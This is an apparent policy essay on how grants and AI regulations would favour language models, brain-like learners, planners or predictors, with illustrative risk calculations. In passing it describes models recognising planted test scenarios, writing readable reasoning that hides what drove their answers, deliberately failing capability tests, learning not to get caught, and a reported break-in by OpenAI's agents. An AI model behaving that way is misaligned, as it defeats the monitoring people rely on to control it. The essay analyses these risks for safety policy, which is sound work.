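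OpenAI's founders started it partly to reduce the danger of one company's lead, but it helped to create a race. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" and hurried to build competing products.

Anthropic followed in 2021, founded by Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues who had left OpenAI. Dario Amodei has said the group believed that models would keep improving as they got larger, and that making them larger wasn't enough without work on safety. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argues that some safety problems appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need access to those models. The company also hoped that competitors would copy its safety practices.

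Anthropic tried to limit the acceleration it caused. It finished training the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. After ChatGPT came out, that restraint had less effect on the race, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Its models now lead several rankings, though nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without the company. Anthropic has also produced much of the evidence about language-model safety, including audits and reports of its own models' misconduct, so it would be unfair to count only the acceleration.

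Both companies built the same kind of AI as their rivals, so they are better evidence about adding competitors than about adding paradigms. They also show that a founder's motive doesn't reliably predict whether a project will replace anything. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it. But OpenAI kept the power to decide when that condition was met.

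### Three replies

#### These projects would exist anyway

Several well-known researchers started alternatives at about the same time. Sutton started Oak Lab, and Jerry Tworek, who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, started Core Automation. AMI Labs raised almost twice its original target. A $5 million grant would hardly affect whether companies like these exist, so a funder needn't feel responsible for them.

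But this reply implies a lower Δq as well as a lower *c*, so the grant is better suited to work the companies would not otherwise do, such as research on social drives at a company that mainly wants a cheaper learner. The funder would still have to ask whether the company would use the results.

#### Variety protects against a shared flaw

If every important AI system is a language model, one undiscovered flaw could make them all fail together. Whether variety helps depends on how people arrange the systems. Suppose two systems each have an independent 10% chance of a dangerous failure. If one checks the other, so that both must fail to cause harm, the risk falls to 1%, but if either can cause the harm alone, it rises to 19%.

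Variety is therefore a good reason to build a different kind of monitor but a bad reason to build a second independent agent. Variety also gives people something to switch to if they discover that language models can't be made safe, but this helps only if they can turn off the language models in time.

#### A monitor isn't a rival

A monitor for existing agents doesn't compete with them for customers, so it avoids most ways of adding risk. But customers may use more agents once a monitor makes them feel safe. If the monitor halves the risk from each agent and customers then run three times as many, the total risk rises by half.

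### A test to apply before funding

A funder can answer the following questions in writing before paying, because afterward any sign of growth will look like success.

| Question | Sign of replacement | Sign of addition |
|---|---|---|
| What will users do with their current system? | Named customers plan to stop using it | They will keep it and use both |
| Which jobs will the new system do? | The same jobs, about as well | Jobs that language models can't do |
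| Where will the money and staff come from? | Developers of language models will move their own teams | New investors and people new to AI |
| Can language models use the main discovery? | It is useful only in the new design | It would make them more capable |
| What happens if someone removes the safety features? | The system works worse | It works as well or better |
| What restrains the old system? | A contract or law ends its use | Nothing |

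The answers about customers and restraint should count most, since a true replacement can also come from new staff or investors. Ineffable shows most of the signs of adding a competitor, because it leaves existing markets to language models and any better reinforcement learning method could also help language model developers. AMI Labs is harder to place. A factory might replace an agent with one of AMI Labs' planners, but language models do badly at most of the jobs the company describes.

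With those answers, the funder can estimate the chance of replacement and compare it with the chance the alternative needs, which was 21% or 71% in the earlier examples. Even 21% would be an optimistic estimate for most alternatives in 2026.

A project that fails the test may still be worth funding in a different form. The funder could pay only for the monitoring use and keep the recipient from selling the system as an agent. An independent reviewer could check each discovery before publication and hold back those that would mainly make language models more capable. To limit the harm from secrecy, the reviewer should release safety tests and failures by default.

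Funders can also pay organizations to replace the leading system. Instead of giving a developer $5 million to build a predictor, a funder could offer a hospital group $50,000 for each language-model agent it replaces with a predictor, up to 100 agents. If the hospitals kept using both, the funder would pay nothing. The contract would have to prevent hospitals from starting new agents just to retire them, and it would work only once the predictor could do the agents' work.

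## Rules that would favor some architectures over others

A funder can pay for an alternative to language models, but restraining language models takes a law or an agreement among companies. Most such rules limit something measurable, such as computing power or data, rather than naming a paradigm, so they burden whichever paradigm uses the most of it. American fuel-economy rules had a similar side effect when they set looser standards for light trucks than for cars, which gave manufacturers a reason to sell more sport utility vehicles.

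### Thresholds for training computation

Training a neural network takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter (an adjustable internal number) for each token it reads. A network with 100 billion parameters that reads 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations. Regulators like to use this total because developers can calculate it before training starts.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, so the network in the example would fall just below the threshold. Developers of models above it must test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine these developers under the Act from August 2026. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, including those used in reinforcement learning as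 well as pretraining. Developers above that threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois have also passed laws based on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* compares them with California's.

Rules that apply only above a set amount of training computation favor systems that need less of it. If Byrnes is right that about 2 × 10^22 operations could train a brain-like learner, that training would use 1/500 of the EU's threshold and 1/5,000 of California's. California's law, SB 53, also covers only models trained on "a broad data set", which might exclude a system that learns entirely from its own experience, such as the one Ineffable Intelligence plans to build.

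Language models may also be falling below the threshold. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user backslashN (2026) pointed to Anthropic's statement that most of its frontier models took no more than 10^26 operations to train, including reinforcement learning. Someone replied that this covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, and that the largest probably took more. Still, a model can be close to the frontier without meeting California's legal definition of a "frontier model".

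Lowering the threshold has drawbacks. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to a proposed cutoff of 10^25 operations because it could burden smaller developers and give richer laboratories an edge, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. A threshold low enough to catch Byrnes's learner would also catch any model the size of GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 operations in 2020. Officials have some flexibility, but they have to notice the dangerous system first. The Commission can designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk, and a California agency must recommend updates to the state's definitions each year.

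For now, these thresholds probably affect companies' choice of architecture only slightly, because the duties they trigger are fairly light. SB 53's largest fine is $1 million per violation, and no company would change paradigms to avoid publishing a safety plan. A ban above the same thresholds would give companies a much stronger reason to look for methods that need less computation.

### Limits on training data

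Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it under copyright. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The EU requires developers to respect copyright owners' opt-outs and publish a summary of their training data. The United States has no comparable federal statute, so lawsuits largely determine what developers pay for text.

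Expensive text makes reinforcement learning more attractive. Suppose a developer can get the same improvement from $1 billion of text or $1.2 billion of reinforcement learning, so it buys the text. If a licensing law meant to protect authors raises the price of text to $1.5 billion, the developer chooses reinforcement learning, and the model learns less from people and more from reward. The developer would probably still start from a language model, since it already has a lot of text. But at the margin, the law would weaken the property that Leike and Byrnes consider the main safety advantage of language models.

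Restrictions on training with human text would hinder Bengio's predictor at least as much, because it needs that text along with a record of who wrote it and when. They would favor a system that learns from simulated experience. Developers could evade strict restrictions by training in another country or by training on new text written by an existing model, which would pass on human habits indirectly.

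Legislators could avoid most of this tilt toward reinforcement learning by putting a levy on revenue from all general-purpose AI, whatever it learned from, and paying authors out of the proceeds. Training on text would then cost no more relative to reinforcement learning than it does now.

### Autonomy, generality and liability

In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposed rules that would favor some architectures more deliberately. He considers AI most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. His rules would be strictest for systems with all three and lighter for systems that lack at least one. He would also cap training at 10^27 operations and running speed at 10^20 operations per second.

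Part of his plan is strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even if it was careful. Suppose that each year an agent would earn its developer $8 million more than a predictor would, but would cause $10 million of harm on average. If victims have to prove carelessness and succeed a fifth of the time, the developer pays an average of $2 million and still prefers the agent. Under strict liability it pays the full $10 million, so the predictor is more profitable.

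This liability rule would help non-agentic predictors and narrow planners, and hinder language-model agents and brain-like learners. A developer might try to escape liability by selling a predictor and leaving customers to add the loop that turns it into an agent. Aguirre would therefore let victims recover full damages from any of the companies responsible. Liability also works poorly for the largest harms. A company worth $10 billion can't pay for a $1 trillion catastrophe, so it has a financial reason to consider only 1% of the damage.

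No government has adopted Aguirre's plan. California dropped liability provisions before passing SB 53, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, cover software, including AI. A victim has to prove the product was defective but not that its maker was careless. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. This rule could make a brain-like learner riskier to sell than a finished model, although its drafters weren't comparing AI paradigms.

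### Requirements to keep reasoning readable

A law could require agents in sensitive jobs, such as moving money between banks, to do any long reasoning in ordinary language, because people can sometimes catch a model's bad intentions by reading its chain of thought.

Current language models could comply with the rule fairly easily, and Bengio's predictor might too, since its Explainer states hypotheses in words. A brain-like learner probably couldn't. The rule is meant to help people understand AI, but it would also exclude LeCun's planners because they compare predicted outcomes as lists of numbers, even though anyone could read the fixed part of their objective.

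A performance test would treat these designs more evenly. Inspectors could plant 1,000 opportunities for an agent to misbehave and require its monitors to catch at least 95% of the attempts, whether those monitors read text, inspect the network or check the written objective. But an agent might recognize the planted opportunities and behave differently in real ones. A rule about text can also be evaded, because a model can write readable reasoning that leaves out what determined its answer.

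The state laws focus on disclosure and don't prescribe how a model must reason. The EU's voluntary code of practice mentions transparent chains of thought only as one example of an emerging safety measure. Companies are therefore free to stop using readable reasoning.

### Restrictions on research into new algorithms

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty to prevent superintelligence. It would ban training above 10^24 operations, monitor training above 10^22, and move any group of more than 16 high-end AI chips, or the equivalent, into facilities that inspectors can watch. Byrnes thinks a team might train a brain-like learner on about ten such chips. Such a project would fall under the chip limit and be hard to find, so hardware limits alone wouldn't stop it.

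The draft therefore also restricts research that would make AI more capable or cheaper to train. This restriction would hinder brain-like learners most, since they depend on an algorithm that nobody has found, but predictors and LeCun's planners need new algorithms too. Restricting all such research would leave language models as the only developed paradigm. That would be good only if language models are the safest paradigm or if the pause lasts long enough for people to choose something better.

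The rule would be hard to enforce because much of this research needs only a few people and modest computers. If 1,000 researchers each had a 1% chance of secretly breaking the rule in a given year, at least one almost certainly would. The rule could still slow progress, since researchers working in secret can't publish, recruit openly or build on each other's results. No government has adopted the draft.

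### Formal safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A health service could refuse to buy any AI without one, or a regulator could require one before sale. A formal safety case includes a mathematical proof, as Dalrymple and colleagues proposed for guaranteed safe AI.

A rule requiring proof of how a system will behave would favor planners with a written objective, especially in narrow jobs such as controlling an infusion pump. It would put language models and brain-like learners at a disadvantage, because nobody can prove much about what such large networks will do. A buyer could accept statistical evidence instead, but it would take about three million tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses. Running that many tests is feasible for a pump controller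 in simulation, but not for an agent that runs a company for a year.

A developer could pass by proving something too narrow. The proof for the infusion pump held for every patient in the world model, but not for real patients with failing kidneys. Buyers would need software to check the proof and experts to challenge its assumptions.

American state laws rely on published safety plans rather than formal safety cases. Buyers such as hospitals and air forces could require safety cases before lawmakers do, because they don't need a new law to set conditions on what they buy.

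### Perplexity and the tilt toward reinforcement learning

The clearest current example of a rule that would unintentionally favor some architectures is a proposal by OpenAI. On November 22, 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies should use a common measure of progress to set shared safety standards. They would agree on limits and not cross them until people could understand and monitor AI well enough. On November 30, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also suggested perplexity as the measure. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that their post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check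 compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

#### How perplexity works

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, based on the −log *p* penalty from pretraining. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 for one token and 1/8 for the next. The penalties are 0.69 and 2.08, which average 1.39. Perplexity is *e* raised to that average, or 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity is better.

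OpenAI publishes the average penalty itself, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss. It tests its models on a collection of its own source code, as KIberblick explains in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026).

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| A later model that produced groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
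| Where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

The log-perplexity figures, from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), show that small differences in prediction can accompany very large differences in ability.

#### Kaplan's reply

Developers measure perplexity before reinforcement learning begins, so a company that has reached the limit can't improve its pretraining any further but can do as much reinforcement learning as it likes. On December 4 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published Anthropic's own figures, but warned about this problem.

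凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设"限速牌"，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his main examples. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, but o1, which had much more reinforcement learning, scored 142.5 on a general capability index, while GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than o3 but scored only 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit on pretraining loss set between those of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

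Kaplan expects that limiting only pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to give models unintended goals. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and Kaplan cites evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

OpenAI's history supports him. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) that the company's pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of the change from chatbots to models shaped by heavy reinforcement learning.

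Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on pretraining. He fitted a line to 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, predicting each one's capability from its perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, capability rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best models overall. A limit could therefore slow progress by about half at most, and the rest would come from methods other than better pretraining. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models. The estimate also leaves out what companies would do with the money and staff that the limit freed from pretraining.

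The bias is even stronger between paradigms. A system that learns only from its own experience would be terrible at predicting text, so it would pass any perplexity limit however dangerous it became. Bengio's predictor should be good at predicting text, so it might be among the first to reach the limit.

#### Evasion and unused ideas

Companies could also worsen a model's perplexity without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never outputs the letter Z. It would give some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones exist.

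Even honest companies can get different scores by dividing text differently. If one model treats a word as a single token and predicts it with probability 1/4, its penalty is 1.39. If another splits the word into two tokens and predicts each with probability 1/2, the word's overall probability is the same, but the average penalty per token is 0.69. Dividing the total penalty by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this discrepancy.

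Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies would keep discovering better algorithms that the limit prevented them from using. If someone lifted or broke the limit, capability could jump. They still support the proposal because it would gain time and create a standard that companies could improve. They would prefer to limit progress in pretraining algorithms as well.

#### Ways to reduce the tilt

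Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining and proposed using it alongside other measurements. Kaplan suggests measuring the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measurements would apply equally to pretraining and reinforcement learning, and evaluators could also use them on a brain-like learner. But they depend on tests, which a model might recognize or deliberately fail, whereas pretraining loss is harder to fake.

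Some voluntary measures don't require choosing a metric. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. That delay applies regardless of how the company trained the model. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. If its staff spent those weeks on reinforcement learning for existing models, the postponement would shift development in the way Kaplan fears.

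Altman connected OpenAI's proposal to the White House Accords, in which AI labs agreed to develop safety standards. By early December 2026, the companies were discussing perplexity limits but had not agreed on one.

### Outcomes or designs

These side effects support a general objection to technical rules, that regulators should say what harm is unacceptable and let engineers decide how to prevent it. Engineers know more about the systems, and technology changes faster than law. A rule that requires readable text could keep everyone using language models long after someone invents a safer design. Companies also lobby for rules that suit their own products.

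California's SB 53 mostly doesn't regulate how AI systems are designed. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes how companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. That evidence is supposed to help legislators write better rules later. But the law didn't cover the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it the month after the break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

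Rules based on outcomes work well when harm is common enough to measure and small enough to survive. A city can count a robotaxi's crashes and withdraw its license. Governments can't regulate AI takeover that way, because once it happened they might no longer be able to respond.

Aviation regulators faced a milder version of this problem. For large aircraft, they want catastrophic failures of a system to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Testing one aircraft for that long would take 114,000 years, so they also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. This rule limits how engineers may design the aircraft but leaves them many ways to comply.

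Some properties of AI are also easier to check in the design than in behavior. Two predictors might give identical answers in every test even if one had learned from the effects of its forecasts. An inspector with access to the training records could see whether either was trained on such feedback. Similarly, whether people can read an agent's reasoning next year depends on decisions its developers make before training.

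The objection is right about most risks but not about the largest ones. A design rule is justified when inspectors can find a dangerous property in the design that tests can't reveal. The rule should describe that property, not a particular architecture, accept other designs that provide the same protection, and expire unless legislators renew it. The Montreal Protocol and the rules after Asilomar restricted specific designs, and countries and agencies changed those restrictions as evidence came in.

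The table shows the likely direction of each rule's effect. The size of the effect depends on how strict the rule is and how well it is enforced.

| Instrument | Language models | Brain-like learners | Explicit-utility agents | Non-agentic predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation threshold | Hinders | Helps, if they need little computation | Depends on their size | Hinders large ones |
| Limits on training data | Hinders, and adds reinforcement learning | Helps | Mostly helps | Hinders |
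| Strict liability for autonomous, general systems | Hinders agents | Hinders | Hinders general ones | Helps |
| Readable reasoning | Helps | Hinders | Hinders if the rule requires text | Helps |
| Restrictions on new algorithms | Protects their lead | Hinders most | Hinders | Hinders |
| Formal safety case | Hinders | Hinders | Helps in narrow jobs | Helps if its guarantees hold |
| Perplexity limit | Hinders pretraining, favors reinforcement learning | Helps | Helps | Hinders |

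## Four decisions worked through with numbers

This section applies the decision rule to four choices that funders and legislators might face now: a grant for a predictor that monitors agents, a change in which brain research to fund, a law on readable reasoning, and a new laboratory. The inputs are all illustrative, and are useful mainly for showing which one matters most and what someone would have to believe to decide the other way.

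Results are in chances per million, so a gain of 10 means that a choice lowers the probability of catastrophe by 10 in a million. The low case combines the values that make a choice look worst, and the high case combines those that make it look best. Both cases are unlikely, because all the unfavorable values, or all the favorable ones, would have to hold at once.

### Published estimates of which paradigm will lead

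The most cited evidence is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). More than three-quarters of respondents thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI (Fortune, 2025). According to The Decoder, 475 people took part, but they could choose which topics to answer questions on. Only 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI (AAAI, 2025), so the AGI figure may also be based on only some of the participants. The survey took place before language models solved major open problems in mathematics.

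Experts still disagreed a year later. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI models would do "Nobel-level" research within two years, while others said that AGI needs a completely different approach.

Someone can doubt that scaling is enough for AGI and still expect a modified language model to reach it first. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, separates "evolutions" of the current paradigm, some of which it describes as necessary for AGI, from paradigm shifts. The possible shifts it lists include pretraining by reinforcement learning and explicit world models, which are roughly what David Silver and Yann LeCun, respectively, are working on.

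Few people have estimated the probability of a paradigm shift. The Manifold prediction market *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* stood at 51% in early 2026. It seems to have had little trading, and it is about the network's design rather than its training, so a brain-like learner built from transformers would count as a yes. In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, Steven Byrnes puts the chance of sufficiently brain-like AGI far above 50%, but that is the chance that it is eventually built, not that it is the first AGI.

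*New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) uses the time since the last big advance to estimate when the next one will come. By this rule of thumb, called Lindy's law, if the last advance came *T* years ago, the chance of another within *t* years is *t* / (*T* + *t*). The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally important advance within three years is 3 / 12, or 25%.

The answer therefore depends on when AGI arrives. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it comes, a median date of 2050. Lindy's law gives a 73% chance of another advance as big as the transformer in the 24 years to 2050. If half of such advances produced a rival paradigm and the rest improved language models, the chance of a rival appearing before AGI would be about 12% if AGI arrives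 in 2029 and 36% if it arrives in 2050, though the rival would still have to overtake language models.

The calculations below use a 70% chance that language models will lead, with a range from 40% to 90%, and assign half of the remaining 30% to brain-like learners. These figures are judgments that the evidence only loosely supports.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule measures the benefit of changing which paradigm comes first, but making either paradigm safer also reduces the overall risk. If language models have a 70% chance of coming first, lowering rA by one percentage point reduces the overall risk by 0.7 points.

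In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that a forecast of a 20% chance gives a decision-maker little information about whether an action would change that chance. This is a serious problem for estimating Δq, but it matters much less to someone who wants to make a paradigm safer, because the value of that work depends directly on how likely the paradigm is to lead.

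### A $50 million grant for a monitor

Suppose a funder pays for a non-agentic predictor that checks the actions of language-model agents.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that language models lead | 40% | 70% | 90% | Forecasts, loosely |
| Their risk of catastrophe, rA | 2% | 10% | 25% | Published estimates |
| Chance that the grant yields a useful monitor nobody else would have built | 1% | 5% | 20% | Judgment |
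| Share of the risk that comes from agents using it | 10% | 30% | 60% | Judgment |
| Share of those agents' risk that it removes | 1% | 5% | 20% | Judgment, but testable |
| Extra agents that reassured customers run | 5% | 2% | 0% | Judgment |
| **Gain per million** | **−0.3** | **33** | **5,400** | |

The values for rA roughly span the estimates by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Carlsmith, and Hubinger. Surveys of researchers' attitudes don't narrow the range much. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. This suggests real worry but doesn't give a probability.

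In the middle case, the first four inputs multiply to 0.00105. Each monitored agent becomes 5% safer, but customers run 2% more of them, so the risk from these agents falls by 3.1% (0.95 × 1.02 = 0.969). The gain is 0.00105 × 0.031, or 33 per million.

The grant goes from helping to harming if customers increase the number of agents they run by more than about 5%. This threshold depends only on how much safer the monitor makes each agent, so the funder can ignore the other four inputs when checking whether the grant helps or harms. If the monitor removed 20% of each agent's risk, customers could run up to 25% more agents before the grant did harm.

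The original rule would badly undervalue this grant, because nearly all the grant's value comes from making language models safer. If $50 million raised the predictor's chance of leading by 0.01 percentage points, with s at one third and a safety advantage of five percentage points, the resulting gain would be less than 2 per million.

### Moving brain-research grants

A neuroscience funder could move $50 million over ten years from research on the cortex to research on the hypothalamus and brainstem, where Byrnes expects to find the rules behind compassion and guilt.

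| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a brain-like learner leads | 2% | 15% | 60% | Forecasts, very loosely |
| Its risk of catastrophe | 20% | 40% | 80% | Theoretical arguments |
| Chance that the grants supply a missing part of a safe reward in time | 0.1% | 0.5% | 3% | Judgment |
| Share of the risk this removes, allowing for developers who ignore it | 2% | 10% | 40% | Judgment |
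| Net rise in the learner's chance of leading, in percentage points | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0 | Judgment |
| **Gain per million** | **−10** | **24** | **5,800** | |

Byrnes would probably put the learner's risk near the high end. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he calls estimates of 50% or less "bizarrely over-optimistic."

In the middle case, safer motives give a benefit of 30 per million. The harm comes from findings that help developers build the learner, and it is reduced by any delay from doing less research on the cortex. If language models carry a 10% risk, the learner's risk is 30 percentage points higher, so raising its chance of leading by 0.002 percentage points adds 6 per million to the overall risk.

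The move becomes harmful if that increase is more than 0.01 points, five times the middle value. A few discoveries about curiosity or play might raise it that much, so the case for the move depends on grant-makers choosing projects carefully. The move is also harmful if brain-like learners have less than a 3% chance of leading. Someone who expects language models to reach AGI by 2029 could easily put the chance that low, and would do better to leave the grants where they are.

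### Requiring readable reasoning

Suppose a legislature is voting on a law that would make developers of the most capable models keep long reasoning in ordinary language.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that language models lead | 40% | 70% | 90% | Forecasts, loosely |
| Their risk of catastrophe, rA | 2% | 10% | 25% | Published estimates |
| Chance that the models would otherwise stop reasoning readably | 10% | 40% | 70% | Judgment, from early research on latent reasoning |
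| Chance that the law keeps the text readable and truthful | 10% | 40% | 70% | Judgment |
| Share of the risk that reading it removes | 2% | 10% | 30% | Judgment, with some experiments |
| Rise in the chance that a riskier rival leads, in percentage points | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | Judgment |
| **Gain per million** | **−1,000** | **720** | **33,000** | |

The benefit again comes from rA, because the law preserves a safety feature that language models already have. Δq only reduces that benefit. If readable reasoning makes models less useful, a developer outside the law's reach might take the lead, and the table assumes that its system would be 20 percentage points more dangerous. In the middle case, readable text lowers the risk by 1,120 per million, and the possibility of a rival taking the lead raises it by 400 per million.

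The law does more harm than good if it raises the rival's chance of leading by more than 0.56 points. The best evidence on this is how much performance models lose by reasoning in readable text. DeepSeek's loss of accuracy was small, which favors the law. If latent reasoning later makes models much better at the same price, legislators should redo the calculation.

This gain is much larger than those from the grants because the table shows the gain if the law passes. The expected gain from campaigning for the law is that figure multiplied by the chance that the campaign changes the vote. If that chance is 1%, the middle gain falls to about 7 per million, and a $10 million campaign would do about as much good per dollar as the monitor grant.

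### $1 billion for a new laboratory

The original rule fits this choice best because the laboratory is meant to put a safer paradigm in the lead. In the table, rA stays at 10%.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the laboratory gets its paradigm to transformative capability when nobody else would | 3% | 1% | 3% | Judgment |
| Chance that the paradigm then replaces language models | 5% | 20% | 80% | Judgment, informed by other technologies |
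| Its safety advantage, rA − rB, in percentage points | 1 | 5 | 8 | Theoretical arguments |
| Chance that the advantage lasts, s | 1/7 | 1/3 | 4/7 | Record of past predictions |
| Harm from speeding up AI, per million | 50 | 18 | 0 | Rough calculation |
| **Gain per million** | **−2,400** | **−345** | **990** | |

Both extreme cases use a 3% chance of success because success increases the good a laboratory does if it replaces language models and the harm it does if it joins them.

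In the middle case, Δq is 1% × 20%, or 0.2 percentage points. Multiplying by s and the safety advantage gives a benefit of 33 per million. But the new paradigm also has a 0.8% chance of arriving alongside language models. If the dangers are independent, that would raise the risk of catastrophe by 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5 percentage points. Multiplying by the 0.8% chance gives an added risk of 360 per million.

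The harm from acceleration is small by comparison. A billion dollars is about 0.2% of a year's AI investment. If 2–5% more investment brings AGI one or two weeks closer, as guessed earlier, the laboratory would bring it less than a day closer. If a year's delay lowers the risk by one percentage point, that speedup raises it by 18 in a million.

The middle case would break even if the chance of replacement were about 76%. A funder could raise the chance toward that level by securing contracts under which customers retire their language-model agents. The estimate undervalues the new system if it would help people control language models, but a funder who expects that can buy a monitor for much less. Even the high case gains only about 50 per million for each $50 million spent, not much more than the monitor's middle case.

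### Preparing for several paradigms

People can also prepare safety work for each paradigm that might lead, instead of picking a winner. Byrnes argues for this in *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*. He sorts possible AGI into brain-like systems, systems like today's large neural networks, and everything else, and thinks all three are likely enough to need contingency plans. Similarly, someone in 1870 could reasonably have guessed that a flying machine would look like a bird, an airship or neither. The Wright brothers studied soaring birds but left out the flapping, and they used propellers, which airships also had.

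Byrnes also wants the work to start early. Enrico Fermi worked out how to control a nuclear chain reaction before he built the first reactor, and Byrnes thinks a rough solution for AGI would be more valuable 20 years ahead than 10. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that leading laboratories already have so much computing power that, if language models stopped improving, the laboratories might find a replacement and scale it up within a few months. Safety researchers who waited until then to start would have very little time.

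Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that governments plan for a range of scenarios and decide beforehand which observations should change the plan. For example, a funder might agree to move money as soon as a system trained without human text matches language models on a broad set of tasks.

Suppose brain-like learners have a 15% chance of leading and carry a 40% risk if they lead, while all other paradigms besides language models have a 15% chance and a 10% risk. Adding language models brings the total risk to 0.07 + 0.06 + 0.015 = 14.5%. The monitor grant addresses only the 7 percentage points from language models, so a $50 million program that covered every paradigm could be about half as effective against each one and still match the monitor's 33 per million.

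The value of such a program doesn't depend on the hardest inputs, which are Δq, s and which paradigm is safer. On these numbers, it also clearly beats the new laboratory. A legislator can support both the program and the readable-reasoning law, so the program doesn't replace voting on the law. But spreading money thinly has a disadvantage, and its size depends on whether safety work on one paradigm helps with the others.

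### Whether safety work carries over

In a reply to *Foom & Doom 2*, Ryan Greenblatt groups language models with MuZero as two kinds of machine learning. He thinks many or most of the techniques he works on, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, would apply to AGI built in either style.

Byrnes finds the two kinds of system "wildly different from an alignment perspective." He argues that human feedback works on language models because it gently selects among behaviors that pretraining already supplied. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the network close to its pretrained version. Without it, a model trained too hard on predicted approval may print the same word over and over. A brain-like learner has to build all its behavior from reward, so its training can't be gentle. It would become a capable agent pursuing whatever the approval score wrongly rewards. The agent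 would also score as well for not getting caught as for avoiding bad actions, and Byrnes expects it to learn not to get caught.

This is a strong objection to reusing human feedback, but it applies less to tests and monitors. Researchers can put an AI in a tempting scenario and record what it does without knowing how it works. They can also reuse whole experiments, such as training a model to have a hidden goal and asking another team to find it. Methods for studying a network's internals might carry over if different networks learn similar representations of the same world. Research on the chain of thought would help least, since a brain-like learner may not write one.

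A test that runs without problems could still give the wrong answer. For example, questions that reliably detect flattery in language models might predict nothing about a system that generalizes differently.

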